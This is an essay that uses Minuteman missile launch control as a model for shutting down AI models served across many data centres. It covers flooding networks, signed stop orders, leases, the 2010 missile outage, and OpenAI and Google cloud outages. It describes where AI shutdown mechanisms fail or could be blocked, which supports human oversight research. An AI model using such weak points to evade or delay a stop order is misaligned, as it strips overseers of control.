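# Minuteman launch control as a model for shutting down distributed AI serving clusters

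## The missile field and the AI serving fleet

Minuteman launch control is the system of buried posts, cables and crews through which the United States Air Force monitors its land-based nuclear missiles and would fire them if the president ordered it. Engineers conceived it in the late 1950s so that a few people could command many unmanned sites spread across open country, even after an attack had destroyed some of the equipment and killed some of the crews.

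Companies that run large artificial intelligence (AI) models now face a roughly similar task. A heavily used model runs in many data centres at once, and anyone who wants to stop it has to reach all of them. "There's no single plug to pull," as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* puts it. Minuteman is a natural source of ideas because it has kept scattered missiles under human command for more than sixty years. Nobody appears to have published a proposal that uses it as a template for AI shutdown, however, so the comparison has to start from the two systems themselves.

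### Flights, squadrons and crews

The Minuteman III is an intercontinental ballistic missile with three solid-fuel stages and a range of more than 6,000 miles. Each missile stands alone in a silo, an underground launch tube with no crew on site. Two officers in a buried launch control centre oversee ten silos, and the centre and its silos make up a flight. Five flights make a squadron, with five centres and fifty silos.

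*United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) lists three missile wings of three squadrons each. The wings are based at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota, and F.E. Warren Air Force Base, whose silos lie in Wyoming, Colorado and Nebraska. Together they have 450 silos and 45 control centres. Missiles fill 400 of the silos, a figure that also appears in Air Force Global Strike Command's official fact sheet, *LGM-30G Minuteman III*, as of April 2026. The Air Force keeps the other fifty "warm", ready to take a missile from storage, so an average squadron has about forty-four missiles in its fifty silos. Two officers staff each centre, so ninety people at a time hold the launch keys for the entire force.

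The Air Force protects its missiles with distance as well as concrete. Each silo is at least three miles from the next and from its control centre, Fox News reports, which makes it harder for one attack to destroy several. The control centres are at least 14 miles from one another and 20 to 150 miles from their support base, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Missile Facilities*. Those figures date from 1999, but they probably still hold for the remaining centres because most of the basic infrastructure is original, as the Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center's *Minuteman III (LGM-30G)* states.

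The post is cramped. Brookings' *Minuteman Launch Control Capsules* describes a steel and concrete shell 59 feet long and 29 feet across, with walls 4 feet thick, around a suspended box about 28 feet long that holds the crew's equipment. The Federation of American Scientists adds that the shell lies 40 to 100 feet down and can run for several weeks without outside help. A crew stays for 24 hours, six to eight times a month, and when the work is light one officer may sleep while the other watches the missiles. Neither can launch anything alone. The National Park Service's account of Delta One, a retired centre, explains that the launch switches were 12 feet apart so that no one person could turn both keys at once. Turning their keys together sends one launch vote, and a launch normally takes votes from two centres.

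*New Sentinel missile system will bring major changes to F.E. Warren* (Tolman, 2026) reports that the Air Force plans to replace Minuteman with a new missile, Sentinel, and has already begun to dismantle parts of the old system. *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos* (Hadley, 2026) describes a plan to replace the 450 old silos with 450 new ones, as many as 120 of them on land the Air Force does not yet own. Kristensen and colleagues cite a 2023 Air Force plan to demolish all 45 launch centres and build only 24 new ones, which could leave each centre with 18 or 19 silos. Engineers chose the current ratio of ten silos to a centre around 1960, and a designer who borrows the layout for another purpose need not assume that ratio is the right one.

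### The whole squadron is the backup

A common simplification gives each control centre a partner. In that picture a crew runs its own ten silos and stands ready to take over ten more, those of a single "sister" flight. The Federation of American Scientists describes the crews' duties in just these terms. As an account of how crews share out routine work it may be fair. As an account of what the equipment allows it is wrong. Each of the five centres in a squadron can monitor and command all fifty silos, and Kristensen and colleagues accordingly write that the five centres control the fifty silos "collectively". (Five is also an odd number, so a squadron would not divide into mutual pairs in any case.)

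Each centre is primarily responsible for its own ten silos. On an ordinary day, its crew monitors them and deals with whatever goes wrong. This responsibility doesn't limit which centres can send commands to those silos.

Sharing all fifty silos among five centres gives much more protection against lost contact than pairing the centres, and it needs no more crews. Suppose that each centre has a one-in-ten chance of being out of action, and that the centres fail independently. With paired centres, a given silo loses contact with both at a probability of 0.1², or one in a hundred. With five centres able to reach it, the silo loses contact only if all five fail, which has a probability of 0.1⁵, or one in a hundred thousand. In practice, one software fault may disable several centres together, which engineers call a common-cause failure, and the gain is then smaller. The calculation also covers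 only contact, since a launch normally needs two working centres. Buried cables make the sharing possible, and if every ground centre loses contact with a silo, E-6B aircraft with launch crews aboard can take command of it.

### How a company serves a large model

A trained model consists of weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte. A chip with 192 gigabytes of memory holds less than a fifth of that, so the company has to spread the model over at least six such chips. In practice it uses more, because the chips also need room for the conversations in progress. A group of chips with one full set of weights loaded is a replica, one running copy of the model. Nothing in a data centre, including a replica, corresponds neatly to a missile.

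A single replica can serve many users at once, but nowhere near millions, so a popular model needs a great many replicas. They all have the same weights, so it makes no difference to a user which one answers.

When someone types a question, the request reaches a gateway that checks the user's account. It then goes to a router, software that spreads requests across the healthy replicas with spare capacity. The chosen replica produces the answer a fragment at a time and sends it back. The next question in the same conversation may go to a different replica in a different building. The same holds for an AI agent, a model that works through a long task with tools such as a web browser or a command line. An agent's task can involve hundreds of requests, and a program outside the model keeps sending them. If a replica fails halfway through, that program can try again, and the router will find another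 replica.

The control plane, which is separate from this request path, is the software that starts, stops, places and restarts replicas. Engineers set a target, such as 200 replicas of a certain model in a certain place, and the control plane counts the running replicas and starts more if there are too few. This helps keep a service up but makes it harder to shut down deliberately. If an engineer kills ten replicas by hand without changing the target, the control plane may replace them within a few minutes.

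Large services also spread out geographically. A cloud region is a group of data centres in one area, and cloud companies try to keep their regions independent, with separate power and control planes, so that a fault in one does not spread. If a region fails, the router can send its traffic elsewhere. A serving site (a data centre, or part of one, that runs the model) is a little like a silo because it has a fixed location and can keep working after its neighbours have failed. Silos and serving sites are both spaced apart to limit the damage from a single event, though cloud companies plan mainly for floods and power cuts rather than nuclear attack.

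Up to three kinds of company may be involved in running one site. The developer trains the model, holds the master copy of the weights and decides which version users get. The cloud provider rents out the chips and runs much of the control plane. The data-centre operator provides the building, power and cooling. One company sometimes does all of this, but a developer may also sell the same model through several rival clouds, each of which owns some of its buildings and leases others.

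These companies can all stop a model, but with very different precision. A developer can withdraw one model and leave its others running. A cloud provider can shut down a customer's machines, perhaps without knowing which model is on them. A data-centre operator can cut the power to a hall, which stops the model along with everything else there. The Air Force does not have this division of control, because it operates the silos, the missiles and the control centres itself.

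### What "shut it down" can mean

People use "shutting down" to mean stopping, pausing or throttling a model. Stopping a model ends its replicas, so the chips no longer compute for it, and anyone who wants it back must load the weights and start again. Pausing it halts the work and saves its current state so that it can resume from the same point later. Throttling it lets it continue at a lower rate, with fewer replicas or fewer requests from each user. Throttling gives people more time when they suspect trouble but are not sure, though it is of little use against a model that can do its damage in a handful of requests.

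In an override, one human authority replaces or cancels another's command, whereas the other three act on machines. For example, a senior official changes a colleague's throttle order to a full stop, or lifts a stop that a colleague ordered by mistake.

Each of these acts also needs a scope. Axios describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's software business MuleSoft, which lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account. It then blocks the credentials the agent would need to continue. Even the widest setting leaves the model running for every other customer. The counterpart of a launch command has to reach the model itself. It is a stop order, an authenticated human command to suspend or shut down the model at one serving site or at all of them. The people authorised to issue it would work in a command centre, the equivalent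 of the launch control centre.

### Always and never

A nuclear weapon must always work when the president properly orders its use, and it must never work otherwise. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Pentagon's 2020 handbook on nuclear matters, states the second demand very broadly: a weapon must "never detonate in any other environment or for any other reason". Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, apply both demands to the command network, which must let crews carry out a presidential launch order in any conditions and must never permit an accidental or unauthorized launch.

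The two demands conflict, because any extra check against a wrongful launch can fail when the order is genuine, and any extra route for a genuine order can also let in an error or an intruder. Much of the Minuteman system serves one demand or the other. The two keys and the second vote help prevent a wrongful launch ("never"), while the five centres with access to all fifty silos, and the aircraft that back them up, help a genuine order get through ("always"). *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* reproduces a passage in which the political scientist Scott Sagan credits Peter Feaver with the phrase "always/never dilemma" and writes that the military commands "have been asked to do the impossible".

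Engineers also approach the two demands differently. The Department of Defense distinguishes reliability, the probability that a weapon works as designed, from safety, which concerns how things fail. Before the weapon receives its enabling and arming signals, the chance of a premature detonation must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million in an accident such as a crash or a fire. Designers meet these limits mostly by passive means, which work whether or not anyone intervenes. One example is the weaklink, a component the weapon needs to detonate. Engineers build it to fail in a fire before the barriers protecting the firing system give way, so that the fire disables the weapon.

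An AI stop order resembles the "always" demand, even though its purpose is to prevent harm, which is the concern of "never". A missile that receives no order stays safely in its silo, but a model that receives no order keeps answering requests, and the control plane keeps replacing any replicas that fail. The stop order must therefore get through, despite broken links and perhaps someone trying to block it, and must take effect when it arrives, as the Air Force requires of a launch order. For this reason, the designer of an AI shutdown system should look first at Minuteman's overlapping control centres, and only afterwards at its more famous keys.

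In one respect, a stop order must be more reliable than a launch order. A squadron loses only two per cent of its force if one of its fifty missiles fails to launch, but a model is still running if one of its fifty serving sites fails to stop. If each site obeys a stop order 99 per cent of the time and the sites fail independently, the probability that all fifty stop is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60 per cent. For a 99 per cent chance of stopping all fifty, each site must fail no more than about once in 5,000 orders.

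A stop order also has a "never" requirement. It must never take effect by mistake or through forgery, because it would cut off every user of the model, which could do serious harm. But a designer can tolerate more false stops than the Air Force could tolerate false launches, because people can usually restart a service and can't recall a missile. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, already favors stopping when in doubt, on a smaller scale. Axios reports that when OpenAI's monitoring system warns staff that an agent appears to be doing something dangerous, the responders must pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes.

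A serving fleet could also borrow from the "never" side by requiring each site to hold a lease, a permission to run the model that expires unless someone renews it. A site that lost contact with every command centre would then stop on its own when its lease expired. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed something similar, with AI chips that would work only with valid authorisation. The drawback is that any long communications failure would cause an outage.

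With those reservations, the parts of the two systems pair off as follows.

| Minuteman | AI service | How well the pair fits |
|---|---|---|
| Silo | Serving site | Approximate. A silo holds one missile that waits; a site runs many replicas that work all day. |
| Missile | Replica | Approximate. A control plane can start a new replica in minutes. |
| Flight of ten silos | Sites in one command centre's primary charge | Close, though the number ten has no special merit. |
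| Launch control centre | Command centre | Close. Both are staffed posts with authority over distant, unmanned equipment. |
| Buried cables | Links that carry stop orders to each control plane | Approximate. The Air Force runs its own cable network; an AI company may depend on other firms' networks. |
| Launch vote | Stop order | Approximate. A vote helps to start an action and normally needs a second vote; a stop order ends an action that is already under way. |

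## How any of five centres reaches any of fifty silos

The Air Force's first intercontinental missiles, Atlas and Titan, hardly needed a command network, because only a few hundred feet of wire separated their control centres from the silos. Minuteman crews were miles from their missiles. *ICBM Command and Control* describes the digital network that engineers designed between 1958 and 1962 to connect them. The Air Force still uses its buried cables. Adkins, an Air Force major who worked on missile programmes, wrote the paper in the 2000s.

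### One command and its reply

The Air Force's Hardened Intersite Cable System connects a squadron's five control centres and fifty silos, fifty-five nodes in all. Four cables run from each centre to a ring of cable around it. The silos in that centre's flight connect to branches off the ring, and some also connect to a neighbouring flight's ring. More buried cable links the flights, so a signal can travel from any node to any other, usually by several routes.

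Suppose a crew wants to check a silo in another flight. An officer selects the silo and enters a command at the console. The centre's equipment encrypts the command and sends it out along the cables. Every silo and control centre that receives the command repeats it, so copies spread through the whole squadron and reach the chosen silo, often from more than one direction. Equipment there confirms that the command is genuine, carries it out and sends the crew an encrypted status message over the same shared cables.

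Adkins calls this method "flooding". On the internet, a router picks a path for each packet of data and has to find another when that path fails. A flooding network doesn't pick paths, so if a plough cuts one of the four spokes, the command still arrives through the others without anyone having to discover the damage first. The network is weakest in the last stretch, where a silo at the end of a single branch is cut off if that branch breaks.

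With flooding, each message occupies the entire network, even if it is only going to a neighbouring node, so the nodes have to take turns sending. Nodes in any such network also have to discard messages they have already repeated, or the copies would circulate for ever. Messages must be short because the Minuteman cable carries only 1,300 bits a second. At that speed a 200-bit command would cross one link in about 0.15 seconds, while a one-megabyte photograph would take an hour and forty minutes.

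The low speed did not matter much in 1962. Crews couldn't change the first missiles' targets remotely, because aiming at a new target meant rotating the missile in its silo. The cable therefore had to carry little more than brief commands and replies.

### Guarding the cable

The original network did not encrypt messages to hide their content, or authenticate them to prove who sent them and that nobody had altered them. The designers relied on the cable itself. It has a strong casing, and the Air Force keeps the air inside at raised pressure. A cut lets air escape and sets off an alarm at the control centre in charge of that stretch, and the crew there sends out a security team. *Hardened Intersite Cable System*, an online account of the cable and its upkeep, states that a loss of one pound per square inch is enough to trigger the alarm. Adkins remarks that farm equipment was more likely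 than a spy to cut the cable.

This protection takes constant work. At Malmstrom, one team maintains 7,200 buried splices, and another keeps records on more than 2,000 landowners and works with 650 utilities to keep people from digging into the cables. Bruce Blair, who served as a launch officer in Montana from 1972 to 1974 and later campaigned to abolish nuclear weapons, called the pressure monitoring "notoriously unreliable" in Time's *Could Terrorists Launch America's Nuclear Missiles?*. Even a perfect pressure alarm could reveal only that someone had opened the cable, not whether a command was forged.

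The Air Force added cryptography in the 1970s, in two overlapping upgrades. The first began at F.E. Warren in 1973. It brought full encryption and let crews load new targeting data into a missile over the cable. Because remote loading also gave saboteurs a new way to interfere, a second control centre continually checks the data while the first transmits it, and any mismatch aborts the transfer. The other upgrade, in 1974 and 1975, gave Minuteman II missiles authentication for commands and status replies, but not encryption. Five of the six missile wings eventually had encryption. The sixth, at Ellsworth Air Force Base in South Dakota, had only authentication until it closed in 1994.

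Encryption slowed a network that was already slow. Adkins writes that commands and responses became "somewhat more lethargic" for the crews, and that few people today would question the need for encryption.

### A radio overlay, and fibre for Sentinel

The Air Force built a second kind of network at Grand Forks in North Dakota and in one squadron at Malmstrom. It used a single backbone cable through the field, with a stub to each silo, instead of rings. A medium-frequency radio system carried the same commands and status reports independently of the cable.

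The two designs protect against different failures. The ring network offers many routes, so it copes well with cuts. But every route uses the same sort of cable to carry the same signals, so a fault in the signals themselves is harder to survive. The other design combines a single cable, which is easy to cut, with radio, a different medium that may still work when the cable fails. Adkins calls the radio version "highly survivable" in theory. But it had so little in common with the older network that the Air Force had to support two separate systems. The Air Force has since closed both fields that used radio.

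When the Air Force studied replacements in 2005, it considered faster signalling over the old cable, a radio network, and optical fibre. The old cable's insulation limits its speed, and in one place a signal must travel 41.7 miles between repeaters, which boost it. Fibre can run for more than 100 miles without a repeater and is immune to the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion. The obstacle was the cost of burying it, which Adkins puts at around $2 billion in 1999 prices.

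Sentinel, Minuteman's replacement, will use fibre. The plan is to join the 24 new launch centres to three wing command centres with roughly 5,000 miles of it across five states, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sentinel ICBM Restructure to Bring ‘More Capability Faster,’ Top Commanders Say*. The Air Force expected to start laying the fibre in 2027, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025). By February 2026 builders had started on the first wing command centre, at F.E. Warren (Defense One, 2026). A trial of installing the lines by horizontal drilling was planned there for the summer, according to The Electric's *Sentinel work continuing; officials considering local impact* (2026).

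The new network's 5,000 miles and Adkins's figure of 32,443 miles of buried cable at the three bases probably measure different things. The online account of the cable gives about 2,100 miles at Malmstrom and 1,535 at Minot, which would leave an implausible total of more than 28,000 for F.E. Warren alone. Adkins's figure may count separate strands or circuits instead of the length of the route. If so, the new network will cover about as much ground as the old one.

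The larger change may be in how many silos each centre can reach. Adkins expected fibre to let a crew command any missile in its wing, and thought a squadron might then need one centre instead of five. Under the Sentinel plan, an even split would give each wing eight centres. If all eight could command all 150 silos in the wing, each silo could be commanded from eight centres, three more than now, with little more than half as many crews on duty across the force. If each centre could reach only its own squadron, a silo would have two or three. A designer of AI command centres faces the same choice. Wide reach provides redundancy with fewer centres, but if every centre can reach every silo, one faulty centre can disturb them all.

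### The outage of October 2010

A squadron at F.E. Warren lost contact with all fifty of its missiles on Saturday 23 October 2010. At nearly two in the morning, a lieutenant called a support centre to report the loss and said, in essence, that they had no idea what was happening. VICE News' *The plan to make America's nukes great again could go horribly wrong* reconstructs the call from Air Force transcripts and emails. At 3:17 a.m. an officer woke a colonel to brief him, and began by assuring him that nothing had launched and nobody was dead.

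The cause was a loose circuit card. About ten hours earlier, a maintenance worker had put a replacement card into a computer called the Weapons System Processor. Investigators found that the card was an eighth of an inch short of fully in its slot, according to the Associated Press' *Margin for error 1/8 of an inch in nuclear world*. (VICE News says a sixteenth.) The fault disrupted the order in which the control centres used the shared cable. An Air Force spokesman quoted in *No Significant Threat From Missile Communication Glitch, Officials Say* (Cronk, 2010) explained that one centre "didn't wait to take its turn" and transmitted in the wrong time slot. The routine queries that centres send to check each missile then jammed the network, which Air & Space Forces Magazine compares to fifty people talking at once on the same walkie-talkie frequency.

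Flooding does not protect against a fault like this one. The rings and spokes carry any node's signals to every other node, and they also carried the signals sent at the wrong moment. Engineers who design car and aircraft networks call a node that transmits out of turn a "babbling idiot" and often fit a separate device to cut it off.

Ordinary failures on the network are rare and small. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that John Noonan, a former launch officer at F.E. Warren, said he had seen contact with a single missile fail "maybe three or four times" in 300 shifts. The loss of fifty missiles at once was a common-cause failure, which the usual calculation for independent faults does not cover. Anyone who judged the system by those separate faults would have thought such a loss almost impossible.

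The crews took about 45 minutes to diagnose and isolate the trouble, then switched control of all fifty missiles to one centre. The shared design helped because one healthy centre could run the squadron once the crews had stopped the interference. Four of the five centres were soon back on the network, and technicians kept the fifth offline to study it. Meanwhile, security teams inspected all fifty silos, which took several hours. Taipei Times (2010) reported that the Air Force afterwards gave crews new procedures for handling a repeat more quickly.

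The 2010 outage was itself a repeat, so another was likely enough. Similar faults involving circuit cards had cut off a whole squadron in June and August 1998. The 1998 investigators recommended some precautions that nobody put into practice, such as laying a straightedge across the top of the cards after replacing any of them, to see whether one stuck out. The 2010 investigators thought this check might have prevented the incident.

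The Air Force maintained that it never lost the ability to launch the missiles (Associated Press, 2010). The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon cites hardware glitch in ICBM outage* adds that backup systems could have fired them, but that commanders left these off because the country was not on high alert. The main backup was the airborne launch crews, who reach the silos by radio and don't need the cable. This makes the Air Force's claim plausible, although nobody tested it that night.

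Blair objected in Time that the Air Force had not addressed the real problem, which was that the crews could no longer detect and cancel an unauthorised launch attempt. By his account, missiles that received an illicit launch command would have waited about half an hour for crews to cancel it, but the crews could not have sent the cancellation. Security teams also could not have reached all fifty silos in that time to insert the safety pins that prevent a launch.

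The Pentagon dismissed this scenario, which requires an intruder or a rogue crew with valid codes. Public accounts of a later classified inquiry conflict. Blair said it had found the missiles vulnerable to a disabling cyberattack, while Robert Morris, a retired colonel who helped write its report, told VICE News that "everything came back clean". But Blair seems to be right that for 45 minutes the control centres had no dependable way to stop a launch, since the backups that officials described in detail were for launching missiles.

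### A channel for stop orders

An AI model keeps running when its operators lose contact with it, so a stop order needs a path that still works when the rest of the service is failing. The Minuteman network suggests that such a path might be small, authenticated, and independent of the system it has to stop.

A stop order needs only about 32 bytes to identify a model, the sites concerned and the action (stop, pause or throttle), and to include a serial number and an expiry time. A common type of digital signature adds 64 bytes, for a total of 96 bytes, or 768 bits. The Minuteman cable could carry that over one link in about 0.6 seconds, so an AI company could send stop orders over almost any connection, including a slow satellite link or an old telephone line. Signatures designed to withstand quantum computers are longer. The smallest version of the current American standard takes 2,420 bytes,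 which would raise the time on the Minuteman cable to about fifteen seconds.

Signing an order to stop a model matters more than keeping it secret, because a company would lose far more if an outsider could forge the order than if an outsider read it. The command centre signs the order with a private key, and each serving site verifies the digital signature with a public key that can't create new ones, so a thief who broke into a site couldn't use anything there to forge a stop order. The serial number guards against replay, in which an attacker records a genuine order and sends it again later. Minuteman is less convenient because its silos hold secret codes, which maintenance crews still had to go out and change by hand when Adkins wrote.

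Signed orders also suit flooding, in which each serving site that receives a valid order passes it to every other site it can reach. The command centre then needs a working link to only one site. The relays don't have to be trustworthy, because a hostile relay can delay or drop an order but can't alter it. This helps when a model runs in several companies' data centres. Each site should check the signature before repeating a message, or an attacker could clog the network with junk. Since the faulty centre in 2010 was a legitimate member of the network, each node also needs a limit on how often it may transmit, enforced by something other than its own main computer.

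Independence is harder to achieve. The channel has to work without the cloud's control plane and the services that the control plane and its engineers depend on, such as the company's login system and the directory that translates machine names into addresses. A second medium would help, as radio did at Grand Forks. Two fibre cables, even from different suppliers, may run through the same duct and depend on the same software at the far end.

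One could reasonably argue against building such a channel at all, because it would give intruders another way in and because rarely used equipment tends to fail unnoticed. The best way to limit the first risk is to build a channel that can slow or stop a model but can't load data, change settings or start anything, so that the worst an intruder could cause is an outage. Restarting can go through a slower and more careful procedure. Regular traffic, such as a signed status query to every site each minute, would reveal a dead link long before an emergency. But status queries jammed the Minuteman cable in 2010, so stop orders should have time slots or bandwidth that routine checks can't use.

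The status replies need the same care. During the outage, the crews received what the Air Force spokesman called "unverifiable info" and had to send people to look at the silos. An AI command centre that receives no reply from a site after a stop order should assume the model there is still running.

### Two cloud outages

OpenAI's outage of 11 December 2024 shows why the ordinary control plane can't be the only route for a stop order. OpenAI ran its models on hundreds of clusters, or groups of machines, under Kubernetes, a widely used program that starts, places and restarts software. That afternoon, engineers rolled out a new monitoring service to all the clusters. Its settings made every machine send the control plane resource-intensive requests, and each request took more work in a larger cluster. The control plane failed under the load in most of the large clusters. Tests had missed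 the problem because the trial cluster was too small to show it.

The failure wasn't visible right away. Programs in a cluster look up each other's addresses through DNS, a directory service that depends on the control plane. Each machine saves recent answers, so most programs kept working with old addresses for up to twenty minutes while the faulty change continued to spread. Then the saved answers expired, and services began to fail everywhere.

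OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024) reports that alerts reached engineers at 3:13 p.m. and that they had found the cause by 3:16. They only had to remove the new service, but that required the control plane, which was too overloaded for them to access. They worked in parallel on shrinking the clusters, blocking the expensive requests, and adding capacity to the control plane's servers. The first cluster recovered at 4:36, eighty minutes after they had found the cause, and the last at 7:38.

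Anyone trying to stop a particular model at 3:30 that afternoon would have been locked out too. Most of OpenAI's services did go down, but only because the directory happened to depend on the control plane. A replica could have stayed loaded and running in a cluster that no engineer could manage.

OpenAI promised several changes afterwards, two of which bear directly on shutdown. The first was a "break-glass" mechanism, an emergency route that would let engineers reach the control plane under any circumstances. It resembles the separate channel described above, but it still needs the control plane to work. The second was to make the machines that serve users less dependent on the control plane, so that they could keep working for longer without it. This makes the service more reliable, but it also makes a similar failure more likely to leave models answering users while engineers are locked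 out. A company that makes this change therefore has a greater need for an independent stop channel.

Google Cloud's outage of 12 June 2025 began in Service Control, a program that checks whether each request to Google's cloud services has permission and is within its quota. Two weeks earlier, Google had added code with a flaw that only a certain kind of policy data triggered, so the region-by-region rollout had not revealed it. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, someone inserted a policy with blank fields. The database copied it around the world within seconds, and Service Control crashed in every region, restarted and crashed again.

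Google had built a "red button" into the new code, a switch that could turn off that part of the program. According to Google's incident report, which appears in full in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), engineers were at work within two minutes and knew the cause within ten. The button was ready to roll out about 25 minutes after the start, and the rollout was complete within 40. So once engineers knew the cause, this purpose-built switch took about fifteen minutes to prepare and up to fifteen more to reach every region.

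These were repairs, and a company might well send out a stop order for a model faster. Still, the figures are a useful check on any claim that a global stop would be immediate. Google employs some of the most experienced reliability engineers in the industry, yet half an hour passed between diagnosis and the repair of the last region, enough time for an AI agent to do a great deal.

The fault had spread around the world in seconds. Google responded by promising to distribute such data gradually, with time to detect errors. This is good practice for almost everything a cloud company distributes, but a stop order should be an exception because it should reach all sites at once. The order's small, fixed format makes this exception easier to justify because each site can reject any message of the wrong length or with a blank field before acting on it, and engineers can test every permitted value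 in advance.

The exception carries a risk, because a mistaken stop order would also take effect everywhere within seconds, and the damage would continue after the order was withdrawn. In Google's largest regions, copies of Service Control restarted together and overloaded the database they all needed, so full recovery in one region took up to two hours and forty minutes. OpenAI had a similar problem when its services all tried at the same moment to download what they needed. A company that stops a model at every site should expect to bring it back in stages over several hours.

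Google's public status page ran on the infrastructure that had failed, so the first notice appeared about an hour after the crashes began. Some customers' monitoring tools were down for the same reason. Google promised to keep its monitoring and communications running even when its cloud is down. It also promised to make Service Control "fail open", which means that requests go through if a check breaks. This is reasonable for a quota check, but it would defeat the purpose of a lease, which is an expiring permission to run a model. Engineers who apply the rule everywhere could remove that safeguard without noticing.

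A more recent incident involved the last step, turning off the machines at one site. On 15 July 2026 the cooling failed in a Dutch data centre that Google uses, and the hall reached 44°C. Google Cloud (2026) records that, for one affected service, staff began shutting down servers and network equipment remotely at 7:00 p.m. Pacific time and finished at 7:55, but turned off only the devices that were "reachable". During the recovery, a technician had to go to the site to restore the console servers, which engineers normally use to manage other machines when the main network is down. The console servers were in the same building as the equipment they managed and had gone down in the same incident. A stop channel's receiver at each serving site would need its own power supply and cooling, and a way to cut off the machines without relying on each one to shut itself down.

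## What happens when a control centre falls silent

If a Minuteman control centre stops responding, its ten missiles stay on alert in their silos and another crew takes charge of them. The Air Force has several layers of backup control centres, the last of them airborne. An AI serving site that loses its command centre keeps running the model, so the two systems need different rules for what happens when contact is lost.

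### Who takes over

When a control centre falls silent, the nearest replacements are the other four crews in its squadron. Their centres already exchange commands and status reports with all fifty of the squadron's silos, so the crews only need to agree on who will take over the silent centre's ten. During the October 2010 outage, a single centre ended up running all fifty.

One of each squadron's five centres is also its command post and coordinates the other four. *91st Strategic Missile Wing, Hardened Intersite Cable System Connectivity* describes the arrangement at Minot, where three of the wing's fifteen centres are squadron command posts and the other twelve are ordinary, or primary, centres. The four primary centres in each squadron report to their squadron command post, which reports to the wing command post at the base. One of the three squadron command posts is also the alternate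 command post, the standby for the one at the base.

F.E. Warren also has an alternate command post. According to Ruano's *Silent Sentinels*, in an emergency at the base, a specially trained crew at the post would direct operations across the entire 9,600-square-mile missile field. The crew would be replacing a lost headquarters, which could happen while every control centre was still working. The post therefore isn't simply next in line after the four neighbouring crews, who replace a lost link to the silos.

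The command posts have authority over other crews but apparently can't control any additional silos. As far as the Air Force's public descriptions show, commands on the cable stay within one squadron. The alternate command post therefore couldn't operate the other two squadrons' missiles itself and would have to direct their crews instead.

If a command post fails, another crew can take over its duties. Air Force Global Strike Command's *Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting (REACT) Crew Operations* (2018) has a section on how a crew does this. Under the same instruction, crews must use "sound professional judgment" in situations it does not cover, and must clear any departure from it in advance if they are within communications range of their superiors. A crew that is cut off therefore has a little more discretion over its routine work, but none over whether to launch.

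### Launch control from the air

If all five centres are gone, or the cable can no longer carry their commands, an aircraft can take over. The Air Force set up its Airborne Launch Control System in 1967 so that the Minuteman force could still launch after an attack, according to the National Park Service's *4ACCS a Unique Organization*. The equipment now flies on the Navy's E-6B Mercury, a modified Boeing 707.

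Each silo has a hardened, roughly cone-shaped antenna that receives the aircraft's ultra-high-frequency signals. *UHF Radio Receiver* shows the antenna beside the access hatch. According to AFCEA's *Modernizing the Airborne Nuclear Launch System*, the aircraft's communications equipment receives a launch order from the national command authorities, and the launch control system confirms that the order is genuine, then transmits the commands to the silos. The National Park Service notes that if one ground centre survives, the aircraft can instead supply the second launch vote.

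The aircraft are there mainly to discourage an attack. Colonel Eric Felt, who managed the system's modernisation, told AFCEA that without them an enemy could disable the force by destroying its 45 control centres. With them, the enemy would have to destroy all 450 silos.

When a missile loses contact with its control centre, its silo automatically begins to accept commands by radio. People still have to fly an aircraft within range and send those commands. *LGM-30 Minuteman III*, a Vandenberg Space Force Base fact sheet, states that the aircraft "automatically assume command and control" of these missiles, but the handover may be slower than that suggests. An aircraft on the ground has to take off and come within radio range, which is a little over 200 miles at an altitude of 30,000 feet because the signals travel in nearly straight lines.

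The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) reports that the Navy is extending the life of its ageing E-6Bs to fiscal year 2038. Their replacement, the E-130J, will only relay orders to submarines. In December 2025 the Air Force announced a programme called Looking Glass-Next to take over the E-6B's other missions, and Congress has restricted some Air Force funds until it receives a plan for buying a new airborne command post. Adkins thought mobile command centres on a faster network could do a similar job for longer and at much lower cost.

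### The six-hour message

In early 2020, Air Force Magazine reported that crews must send their missiles what amounts to a "stand-down" order every six hours. It said that if a crew didn't answer the prompt within ten minutes, the missiles would start checking for a launch command from an aircraft. This sounded to some readers like a "dead hand", a machine that retaliates by itself once its operators are dead.

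A missed reply from a control centre never launches a missile. The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger* quotes Robert Hopkins, a retired Air Force pilot and historian, who pointed out that any other control centre can answer in place of the silent crew. Hopkins wrote that a missed reply "escalates inquiries", and added that no command aircraft was in the air to respond to one anyway.

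The name "stand-down" is misleading, because the missiles remain on alert after the crew replies. The reply seems to keep the radio route closed for another six hours. If nobody replies, the route opens, but a launch would still require an aircraft within range, a valid order and the right codes. The missiles also point at open ocean by default, so someone would have to retarget them first.

If the timer were the only trigger and an attack destroyed all five centres one minute after they had answered a prompt, the silos would not respond to the aircraft for another six hours and nine minutes, which is a long time in a nuclear war. Felt's account suggests a faster trigger. He told AFCEA that a silo switches to its radio when it loses communication with "one of the launch control centers", though it would make more sense for the silo to switch only after losing all five. The public accounts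 don't settle how the switch is triggered, and the Air Force may well use both a timer and a check on the link.

### Two ways to treat silence

When a Minuteman control centre falls silent, more people are allowed to command its missiles. If a crew drops out, four others can replace it, and if all five drop out, the silos accept orders from an aircrew. This suits a weapon that is meant to deter and does no harm while unused.

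The Soviet Union seems to have applied the same idea to its national leadership with a system called Perimeter. In the journalist David Hoffman's account, a Soviet leader who was unsure whether an attack was real could switch the system on. If the leadership then died, the decision whether to launch would pass to three duty officers in a deep bunker. The War Zone contrasts this with early Western accounts, which described a more automatic machine that would order a launch if it detected a nuclear attack and lost contact with military commanders.

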